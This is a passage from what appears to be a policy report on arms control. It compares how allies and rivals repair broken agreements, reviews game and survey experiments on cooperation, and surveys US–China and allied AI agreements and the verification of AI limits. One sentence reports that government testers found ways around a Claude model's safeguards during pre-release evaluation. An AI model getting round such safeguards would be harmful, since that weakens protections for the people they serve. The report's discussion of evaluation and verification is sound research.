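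Taiwan resumed its nuclear weapons work in the 1980s. The United States learned the details from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the institute responsible, who had been working for the CIA. He fled to the United States in January 1988, and within months the United States had pressed Taiwan into closing the reactor permanently. The two were no longer formal allies by then. The United States had recognised the government in Beijing and therefore ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, after giving the year's notice the treaty required.

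Both programmes show that an ally may cheat when it doubts its protector, and that spies and inspectors were needed even between friendly states. They also show that a state is much easier to bring back into compliance when it depends on the country enforcing the agreement. South Korea and Taiwan gave way because they needed American weapons, credit and protection.

### CoCom and the submarine propellers

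From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on sales of advanced technology to communist countries through CoCom, a committee in Paris. CoCom had no founding treaty and no inspectors. Each government promised to enforce the limits on its own companies.

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules banned the sale, so the companies told their governments that the equipment was simpler than it was. American officials believed the machines helped Soviet submarines run more quietly, though the submarines were getting quieter before the machines arrived.

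CoCom learned of the sale at the end of 1985 from a former employee of the trading company that had arranged it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They investigated properly only after the United States brought them more evidence, and the affair became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Japanese courts convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its managers. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and both Japan and Norway tightened their export controls. In 1988 Congress imposed a three-year ban on imports from the two companies directly involved.

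Companies committed the breach in secret, and governments failed to look for it. Norwegian police also found that firms in several other CoCom countries had made similar sales. The allies repaired the system fairly quickly but could not get the machines back.

### Do allies repair agreements more easily?

Allies broke about a third of the promises that wars tested. They may differ from rivals in what happens after a broken agreement, because allies have more reasons to reconcile. Three more cases help to test this.

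In 1957 the Soviet Union promised its ally China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to build one. Khrushchev broke the promise in 1959, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. New Zealand refused entry to an American warship in 1985 because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States responded in 1986 by suspending its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their treaty with Australia. The two countries are on good terms and have resumed most military cooperation, but the United States has never formally restored the obligation.

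The last case is between two rivals, India and Pakistan, which declared in 1992 that they would not make or acquire chemical weapons. Five years later India revealed a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes. India may have made the weapons before 1992, but Pakistan had not known about them. India disclosed the stockpile because it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it finished destroying the weapons under international inspection in 2009.

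| Agreement | Relationship | Time from discovery to repair |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's nuclear promises | Allies | About a year, with small breaches later |
| Taiwan's nuclear promises | Allies, then informal partners | About a year, then a new breach and a second repair within months |
| CoCom | Allies | Two to three years |
| British–American nuclear cooperation | Allies | 12 years |
| ANZUS | Allies | Not formally restored after 40 years |
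| Soviet nuclear help to China | Allies, then rivals | Never |
| ABM Treaty (Krasnoyarsk radar) | Rivals | Six years to a Soviet promise to dismantle it |
| Chemical weapons declaration | Rivals | 12 years to destroy the stockpile |
| Indus Waters Treaty | Rivals | Not repaired after 19 months |
| Korean military agreement | Rivals | Not repaired after 21 months, when Lee made his promise |

The fastest repairs were between allies, which supports the suggestion. But in all three cases the United States was the injured party, and the other side depended on it for protection or trade. When the United States broke a promise to Britain, the repair took twice as long as it took the Soviet Union to give up its radar. Dependence seems to explain the speed better than friendship does. Neither Washington nor Beijing could make the other comply as Washington did with Seoul, and an agreement between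 two equally strong allies might also be slow to repair.

The Soviet–Chinese case points to a problem with comparing allies with rivals. Allies who fail to repair a serious breach may stop being allies and be remembered as rivals. If we count only the alliances that lasted, allies will look better at repair than they are. Secrecy makes them look worse, because allies can settle many breaches privately and historians may never hear of them. We cannot tell which bias is larger from ten cases chosen because they are well known.

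These cases are clearer evidence that allies can safely wait after an agreement breaks down. Britain went twelve years without American help and had to pay for its own bomb, but it never had to fear an American attack. The United States can leave the ANZUS obligation suspended because New Zealand is not a threat. Between rivals, delays this long could be dangerous.

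## Laboratory games and survey experiments

Experimenters can randomly assign participants to partners. The groups should then be alike on average except for the partner they face, which removes the selection effect that complicates the treaty data. But most participants are students or ordinary citizens, with a few dollars or nothing at stake.

### Cooperating with outsiders

Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 experiments in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) to measure how much more people cooperate with members of their own group than with outsiders. The average difference was 0.32 standard deviations, which is small to medium. At that size, a randomly chosen person paired with an insider would cooperate more than a randomly chosen person paired with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

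The difference was larger in games like the prisoner's dilemma (0.42), where each player's result depends on what the other does, than in games like the dictator game (0.19), where one player divides some money and the other has no say. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, explain that the dictator has no reason to wonder what the other player will do, so the game mostly measures how much people want to help. In a prisoner's dilemma, people may also hold back because they expect an outsider to cheat. The two averages come from different experiments, but they suggest that expectations explain a good part of the favouritism. This would be encouraging for arms control, since monitoring can change what a government expects a rival to do even if it can't change how the government feels about that rival.

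*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of nationality on cooperation with 18,411 participants. In a form of prisoner's dilemma, each participant had ten units of money and decided how many to give to a partner, who received double that amount and had the same choice. Participants gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or partners of unknown nationality, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.38 in China and 0.23 in the United States. Most participants played for hypothetical money, but real payments in three countries did not change the result.

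Participants also gave more when they believed their choices would appear online, whatever the partner's nationality. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that concern for reputation increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders. Publicity may therefore help agreements between rivals as well as between friends.

Neither the combined experiments nor the 42-country study tests rivalry very well. The foreign partners could be from any of 16 countries, and they could not use what they gained to build weapons. Both found that people were mainly favouring insiders rather than trying to hurt outsiders, but according to the 2021 study, a prisoner's dilemma may be a poor way to detect a wish to do harm. The experiments show that people cooperate a little less across national borders, but they do not show how much less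 people would cooperate with a military enemy.

### Games with an uncertain end

Researchers can mimic a long relationship by having a computer decide at random after each round whether the same two people will play another. A 90% chance of another round has the same role as a discount factor of 0.9 in the theory of repeated bargaining.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The table shows the paper's estimates of how many players would cooperate in the first round, for one set of payoffs. A "game" here is the whole series of rounds with one partner.

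| Player's experience | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the chance of playing each other again, as the theory predicts, but beginners hardly do. Two governments negotiating their first limits on a new technology may be more like beginners, although they have advisers and far more time to think.

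With the payoffs in the middle column, cooperation is possible in theory once the chance of another round reaches one third. But when that chance is 50%, only half of the players cooperate, even with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile despite considerable doubt about what the other player will do.

The theory can include this doubt. In the earlier invented example, two states that are indifferent to each other's gains need a discount factor of at least 0.50, or 0.60 if each sees an even chance that the other will cheat from the start. For rivals that subtract half of the other side's points from their own, the same doubt raises the threshold from 0.78 to 0.87. Rivals also have more reason for doubt, so the threshold that ignores it probably understates how hard agreements between them are.

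The theory better predicts where cooperation will fail. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) found that when the payoffs and the chance of another round made cooperation unsustainable in theory, it fell to low levels as players gained experience.

Players in all these games saw exactly what their partner had done, which governments seldom do. In 2009 Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette gave players only a noisy signal of each other's choices, and cooperation fell as the noise increased. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, a computer sometimes carried out the opposite of what a player had chosen, so an apparent betrayal could be an accident. People still cooperated a good deal when the gains from cooperating were large enough. The most successful players tended to overlook a first betrayal, and many went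 back to cooperating after punishing one.

The American–Soviet commission for SALT I similarly discussed suspicious silos in private before either government retaliated. But patience is riskier for governments than for these players, because the computer made its errors at random, whereas a state can try to disguise a deliberate breach as an accident.

### When one side is growing stronger

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a game in which a longer future should make cooperation harder, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it makes cooperation easier. In each round, player A offers B a share of a resource. If B accepts, they divide it and may go on to another round. If B refuses, both pay a cost and a lottery gives the whole resource to one of them. The lottery represents a war, and a player's strength is its chance of winning, which changes after the first round.

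Suppose that the resource is worth 10 points per round and that fighting costs B 2 points. B has an 80% chance of winning a fight now, but only 20% from the next round on. (These numbers are invented.)

| Chance of each further round | What B can expect from fighting now | Most that B can expect from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.4 points | 10.3 points |
| 70% | 24.7 points | 13.3 points |

When the future is short, A can keep the peace by giving B nearly everything in the first round. When it is long, even giving B everything in that round is not enough, because the winner of a fight would keep the resource for longer. A would like to promise B a generous share later, but B knows that once A is stronger, A will have no reason to keep the promise.

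Tingley paid participants according to their results and found that they behaved largely as the model predicts. Raising the chance of further rounds made costly breakdowns more frequent, particularly once participants had practised. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas independently found a similar effect with a different game.

The participants had no history of hostility, so this kind of failure can happen without dislike. It requires only that one side is about to become stronger and cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength. Allies are partly protected because they do not expect to fight each other. For rivals, the result suggests that an agreement should limit the change in strength, because a promise about how the stronger side will behave later is much less useful.

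### Hawks, doves and public support

A leader who makes peace with an enemy also has to worry about opponents at home. President Nixon was a well-known anti-communist, and many people think this protected him from accusations of weakness when he visited China in 1972. It is hard to tell from historical cases whether hawks are better protected than doves, because doves may make an offer only when they expect the enemy to welcome it.

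*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) used survey experiments in which Americans read about an imaginary president with a reputation as either a hawk or a dove. Hawks who tried to reconcile with a foreign enemy got more support than doves who did the same, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

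This is consistent with Nixon signing SALT I and Reagan signing the INF Treaty. It also suggests that a hostile political climate can make an agreement easier to defend at home if that climate has put in power a hawk who wants one.

But an agreement also depends on how the enemy responds. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that hawks may be at a disadvantage abroad that could cancel out their advantage at home, because foreign governments have more reason to doubt their sincerity. A larger concession may help to overcome this doubt. An experiment that measures only domestic support therefore cannot show whether hawks reach more agreements.

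### Seeing the other side's fear

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek used parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether rivals can ease the security dilemma by imagining how their own military preparations look to the other side. They found signs of the security dilemma in both publics. People tended not to realise how threatening their own country's actions could appear. Asking them to take the other side's perspective helped less than many scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when people saw the other country as a threat to their own goals or identity.

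This makes sense if someone already believes that the rival is aggressive, because thinking harder about what an aggressive government wants is likely to make it seem more dangerous. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on American competition with China, Abbe (2026) similarly warns that taking the other side's perspective can amplify a conflict. Abbe argues that American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto China, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial.

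*Thawing Rivalries and Fading Friendships*, a survey experiment on enemies becoming friendlier and allies drifting apart, found that people's political belief systems strongly affect how they judge another state's intentions. A concession that reassures one administration therefore might not reassure the next.

These experiments support the security dilemma as a description of how people think, but give little support to empathy as a remedy. Inspections and data exchanges have the advantage that neither side has to guess correctly what the other is thinking.

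### Support for limits on weapons and AI

Americans say they favour some strict limits on AI weapons. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Respondents considered arguments for and against an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that a ban could give an advantage to enemies that used them. According to CISSM, the university's centre for security studies, 74% then supported working towards a treaty and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

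The survey combined the ban with the agency, so it cannot show how much support depends on enforcement. A better test would randomly assign respondents to consider the same treaty with or without inspections, and with either an ally or a rival as the other party.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents evaluated possible policies with different combinations of features. People generally preferred international to national regulation of AI, and safety to innovation. This shows that the public does not reject international rules as such. It is weaker evidence on an agreement with a rival, because people may like the idea of international rules more than a particular deal with a country they fear.

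An earlier experiment did mention China. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race. Respondents agreed with both statements about equally, and most of the messages they read beforehand made little difference. The exception was a message about the dangers of an arms race, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. People who read it were also more likely to think that the two policies conflicted. Support for cooperating with a rival therefore does not imply support for military restraint, unless people see that one may require the other.

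Fear of AI does not necessarily make people want restraint either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The survey can't show why, but some of them may have wanted their own country to have the technology before an enemy did.

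### Students, voters and officials

Surveys of voters are good evidence of what voters will accept but less direct evidence of what governments will do, and many cover only one country. *Bringing the Public Back In* counts 27 articles with survey experiments on Americans in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* alone between 2020 and 2024, just over a tenth of the journal's output.

Officials may not think very differently from voters, however. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each with one result from political elites and one from the public, and concluded that political scientists had overstated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This makes it more reasonable to generalise from surveys of the public to officials, at least about the direction of an effect. But most elites in such experiments also answer hypothetical questions, without the intelligence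 reports or responsibility they would have in real negotiations.

Documents can help fill this gap. *The Damocles Delusion* examines whether feeling powerful makes people see more threats, and finds this pattern among Russian elites, in an experiment in the United States, and in American foreign policy documents from the Cold War. In those documents, a sense of American power went along with greater perceived threats from the Soviet Union and China. Officials wrote many of them in private, so they were not just trying to persuade voters. If the pattern is general, two powerful rivals may each overestimate the danger from the other even when neither is falling behind.

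Most experiments test individuals, but governments make decisions in groups. In a large experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. A costly gesture that persuades most survey respondents might therefore have less effect on a committee of advisers. A clean inspection report might also have less effect if the committee had already decided that the rival was cheating.

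## AI agreements reached so far by rivals and by allies

Governments have now reached a few agreements on AI, which add to the evidence from games and surveys. The United States and China have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither can check whether the other keeps these promises. The United States and its allies have gone further by testing models together, though they have rarely agreed to limit the models.

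### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Three allies, the United States, Britain and France, made a similar but broader promise in 2022, two years before the Lima statement. They said they would keep humans involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. If software analysed radar data and sent a president a warning of incoming missiles, the Lima statement would allow the president to act on it even if nobody had checked the warning. The allied promise would also require a person to be involved in producing the warning.

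Here, unusually, rivals and allies made promises on the same subject, and the allies promised more. But the three allies were restating their existing policies, and they did not agree to any checks either. Like the Seabed Treaty, the Lima statement may not have changed anything, since neither government is known to have planned to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. The statement could become more useful if faster missiles make automation more tempting.

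### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI but announced no concrete result, and no second round followed under Biden. The two governments took up the idea of talks again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, called the promise of the channels announced there "uncertain".

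In September, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed to set up an AI dialogue as part of US-China trade talks and held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own account. The table compares the American wording, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

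| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two accounts probably describe the same agreement. But the term usually means AI far more capable than people, and an American government that read it that way could later argue that the agreement covers hardly any present-day incidents.

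Neither account defines an incident, which is a more immediate problem. According to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the original proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. A government could apply that description to almost any large cyberattack, or refuse to apply it to one it wanted to hide. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two sides had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

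Some people on the Chinese side seem to want these details settled. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* describes a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. The post cites people involved in the negotiations, who suggested agreeing on what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, and how quickly to report them. Bessent's list of possible topics overlaps with theirs. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, it includes autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

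There is no clear confirmation that the November round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had set it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) still described it as due that month in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*.

There is also no public sign that either side has used the incident channel, so nobody outside the two governments can say whether it works. Earlier channels between the two countries failed when relations were tense. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Relations could easily be as tense during a serious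 AI incident, particularly if each government suspected the other of causing it.

Warnings also pose a milder form of the security risk that makes rivals wary of inspectors. A government that admits it has lost control of a model reveals a weakness in its security, and perhaps what the model can do. It has most reason to send a warning when the incident could spread and the other side would otherwise mistake it for an attack, so the channel may work for some incidents and not others.

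### What Bessent announced in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the speech, in which he also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. Bessent was stating his expectation, and China had not publicly promised to describe its tests. Explaining how to test a model reveals much less than letting a foreign government test it, so an exchange is easier for rivals to accept, but it would not allow either side to check the other's models.

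Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

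These are very different commitments. A drone that chose its own target during a war would violate the first, but it would comply with the second as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. Commanders in modern armies already order major operations, so the second commitment would require little change from either side.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account is also vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but a weaker commitment,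 because China could deny agreeing to it without contradicting anything it has published.

Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without defined limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in every decision but might not really be making it.

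Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

### Testing between allies

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI testing in April 2024. Each had set up a safety institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. The institutes agreed to develop common methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore exchanging staff. The memorandum is not legally binding and does not require any company to hand over a model.

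The institutes soon did more than the memorandum required. With the companies' permission, they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before each model's release in late 2024. They examined how much the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. Both institutes found ways around the Claude model's safeguards. Such findings are useful to a friendly government that wants the developer to fix the problem, but also to a rival that wants to exploit it.

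The arrangement has survived changes of government in both countries. In 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as both governments moved away from the word "safety". The British institute still tested American models before their release in 2026.

A wider group began work in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. None is a rival of the United States, though not all of them are military allies. China is not a member of the group, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

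Britain, Singapore and the United States tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in the network's first joint exercise and compared how differences in method affected the results. Later exercises tested models in several languages and examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Anyone could download Llama 3.1, so testing it required no access that a rival would have had to refuse. The United States and China could have run a similar test without revealing much, so the absence of one does not show that the security risk was too great.

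Allies as well as rivals have suspended agreements over conduct that the agreements did not cover. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology deal with Britain, which included AI, because of complaints about British trade policy. India and South Korea have suspended agreements with their rivals in the same way.

In June 2026 the United States reportedly suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. It is unclear whether British government testers also lost access. If they did, the case would resemble the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear research. But the 2024 memorandum does not promise access to any particular model, so even a complete suspension would not have broken it. Britain can offer goodwill and expertise, but it has no strong claim to access.

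The European Union has the most demanding rules. Under its AI Act, developers that offer the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from them and fine them. Most EU members are NATO allies, so the Act shows that friendly states can accept binding rules on frontier AI. But they did so through institutions they had built over decades, and few of the companies affected are European. The Act also exempts military uses.

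The United States, Britain and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires members to protect human rights and democracy when they use the technology. The convention does not cover national defence, so it does not restrain military competition even among allies.

### Declarations on military AI

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, for example, to review whether new systems are lawful, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including most NATO members but not China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

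The first version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version, published in November 2023, left this out. A year later, Xi agreed with Biden to a narrower form of this commitment. A rival may accept a commitment that a group of friendly countries does not, especially when the group has dozens of members.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, backed a more detailed text. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. They included Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, but not the United States or China.

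Members of a UN convention on conventional weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without producing a treaty. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A group of experts was due to report in 2026 on what a legal instrument might contain. In December 2025, more than 150 states voted for a General Assembly resolution encouraging the work, but the United States and Russia voted against it. China has said it supports a ban on some fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might not cover anything an army wants to use.

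### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Parties | Obligation | Access given | Verification | Legal force | Strain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear promise (2022) | Allies: US, Britain, France | Keep humans involved in informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | None | None | Political promise | No known test |
| Lima statement (2024) | Rivals: US, China | Keep human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None | Political promise | No known test |
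| Dialogue and channel (September 2026) | Rivals: US, China | Discuss risks, warn of serious incidents | None | None | Political promise | New chip controls in November, no known use of the channel |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Rivals: US, China | Describe how to test models | None to the models | None | American expectation | Too new |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | Rivals: US, China | Keep humans involved in military decisions, perhaps only major ones | None | None | Unwritten | Too new |
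| UK–US memorandum (2024) | Allies | Develop methods and test together | Unreleased models, if companies agree | No limits to verify | Not binding | New governments, suspension of a wider deal |
| International network (2024) | Allies and partners | Compare methods, run joint tests | Models used in the tests | No limits to verify | Not binding | Change of name and emphasis |
| EU AI Act (2024) | EU members, mostly allies | Make developers assess and reduce serious risks | Commission can demand information | Commission can investigate | Binding, with fines | Main powers date from August 2026 |
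| Council of Europe convention (2024) | US, Britain, EU and others | Protect human rights and democracy | None | Members report on their own conduct | Binding if ratified | Too new |
| US-led military declaration (2023) | Nearly 60 states, without China or Russia | Review, train and keep control | None | None | Not binding | No known test |
| REAIM texts (2023–2026) | Different states each time | General principles for military AI | None | None | Not binding | US and China both stayed out in 2026 |
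| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Members of the convention | None yet | None | None | None yet | US and Russia opposed the 2025 resolution |

Chips have caused the most visible strain between the two rivals. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had already accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while limiting exports. Trump and Xi still met three days after the new restrictions, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting.

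This is a fairly weak test, because keeping the dialogue required little of either side and both wanted to preserve a truce in their trade dispute. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The same officials lead the AI dialogue and the trade talks, so a collapse of the truce could end both.

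The AI agreements between the United States and China go back only two years, too short a time to show whether they will last. The ABM Treaty held for decades before the United States left it, and a secret breach of the Lima statement could go unnoticed for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Agreements between allies are not much older, and most have not yet required a government to give up anything it wanted.

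### Rivalry or unwillingness to regulate?

The United States has no agreement with Britain or Japan to limit frontier AI, which suggests that rivalry is not the main reason it has none with China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Fear of Chinese cheating is a poor explanation for their refusal, because the statement contained no limits for China to break.

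The REAIM summits suggest the same thing. The United States endorsed the texts in 2023 and 2024 and rejected the one in 2026. It was a rival of China throughout, but its government had changed. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. A government with this view would be reluctant to accept limits whoever the other party was.

But competition with China is also one of the reasons for that reluctance. According to KJZZ, Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. Rivalry with one country can therefore prevent an agreement with another, so comparing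 American agreements with Britain to those with China will understate the effect of rivalry.

To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether each government would accept a limit if it were sure the other would keep it. If so, better verification could help; otherwise the problem is closer to Deadlock, and even perfect inspections would make no difference. Trump's offer of guardrails for "the two of us" is slight evidence that he would accept some limits if China did. But he made it after an election campaign in which voters in both parties had turned against unrestricted data centres, so domestic politics may explain it just as well.

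Rivalry better explains who gets access to models. British officials have tested unreleased American models and found holes in their safeguards, while the United States and China have discussed only an exchange of testing methods. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this, since Britain is unlikely to use what it learns to attack the United States. The difference is smaller for models that anyone can download. CAISI tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing China's permission, much as each superpower counted the other's missile silos by satellite. But it could test them only after DeepSeek released them, and a country that wants to hide its most dangerous model will not release it.

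## Technical studies of verifying limits on frontier AI

Foreign testers cannot examine a model that its developer keeps secret, so a limit on frontier AI would have to apply during training. A rival country would then need evidence about what happens inside data centres that also hold commercial and military secrets. Since about 2020, researchers have worked on ways to get this evidence, often with the United States and China in mind.

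### Why AI looks hard to control

Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, but states have still managed to limit some of it. To explain why they limited some technologies and not others, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much an inspector would see beyond what the agreement covers. Some technologies changed over time and count as more than one case, so there are 29 cases in total.

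| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with several kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear material. Some agreements, a few with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements |

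Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right group the "dead zone", because inspectors would need to see a lot and would learn too much. Space technology entered it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons but failed to reach an agreement. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections might reveal too much.

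AI was not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe conclude that it belongs in the dead zone. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one from outside, and an inspector who examined its inner workings might learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments limit how states use AI rather than what AI they possess, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

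This forecast is reasonable for a ban on military AI that leaves civilian AI alone. It is less convincing for a cap on the size of training runs, which would apply to military and civilian AI alike. Inspectors would not need to know what a model was for, only whether a data centre was doing a large training run or other work. Integration would still be a problem, since the same data centre may serve banks and intelligence agencies. A cap on very large runs is therefore more like the old limits on warships, which were easy to recognise but full of secrets. As the runs that matter get smaller, they become harder to distinguish from other work, and the cap moves towards the dead zone.

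Limits on a technology can also become easier to verify. In 1964 the United States wanted inspections for a freeze on missiles, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets for missiles and spacecraft and launched both from similar pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Governments could try something similar for AI by keeping large training runs in separate, declared data centres.

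### Why proposals count compute

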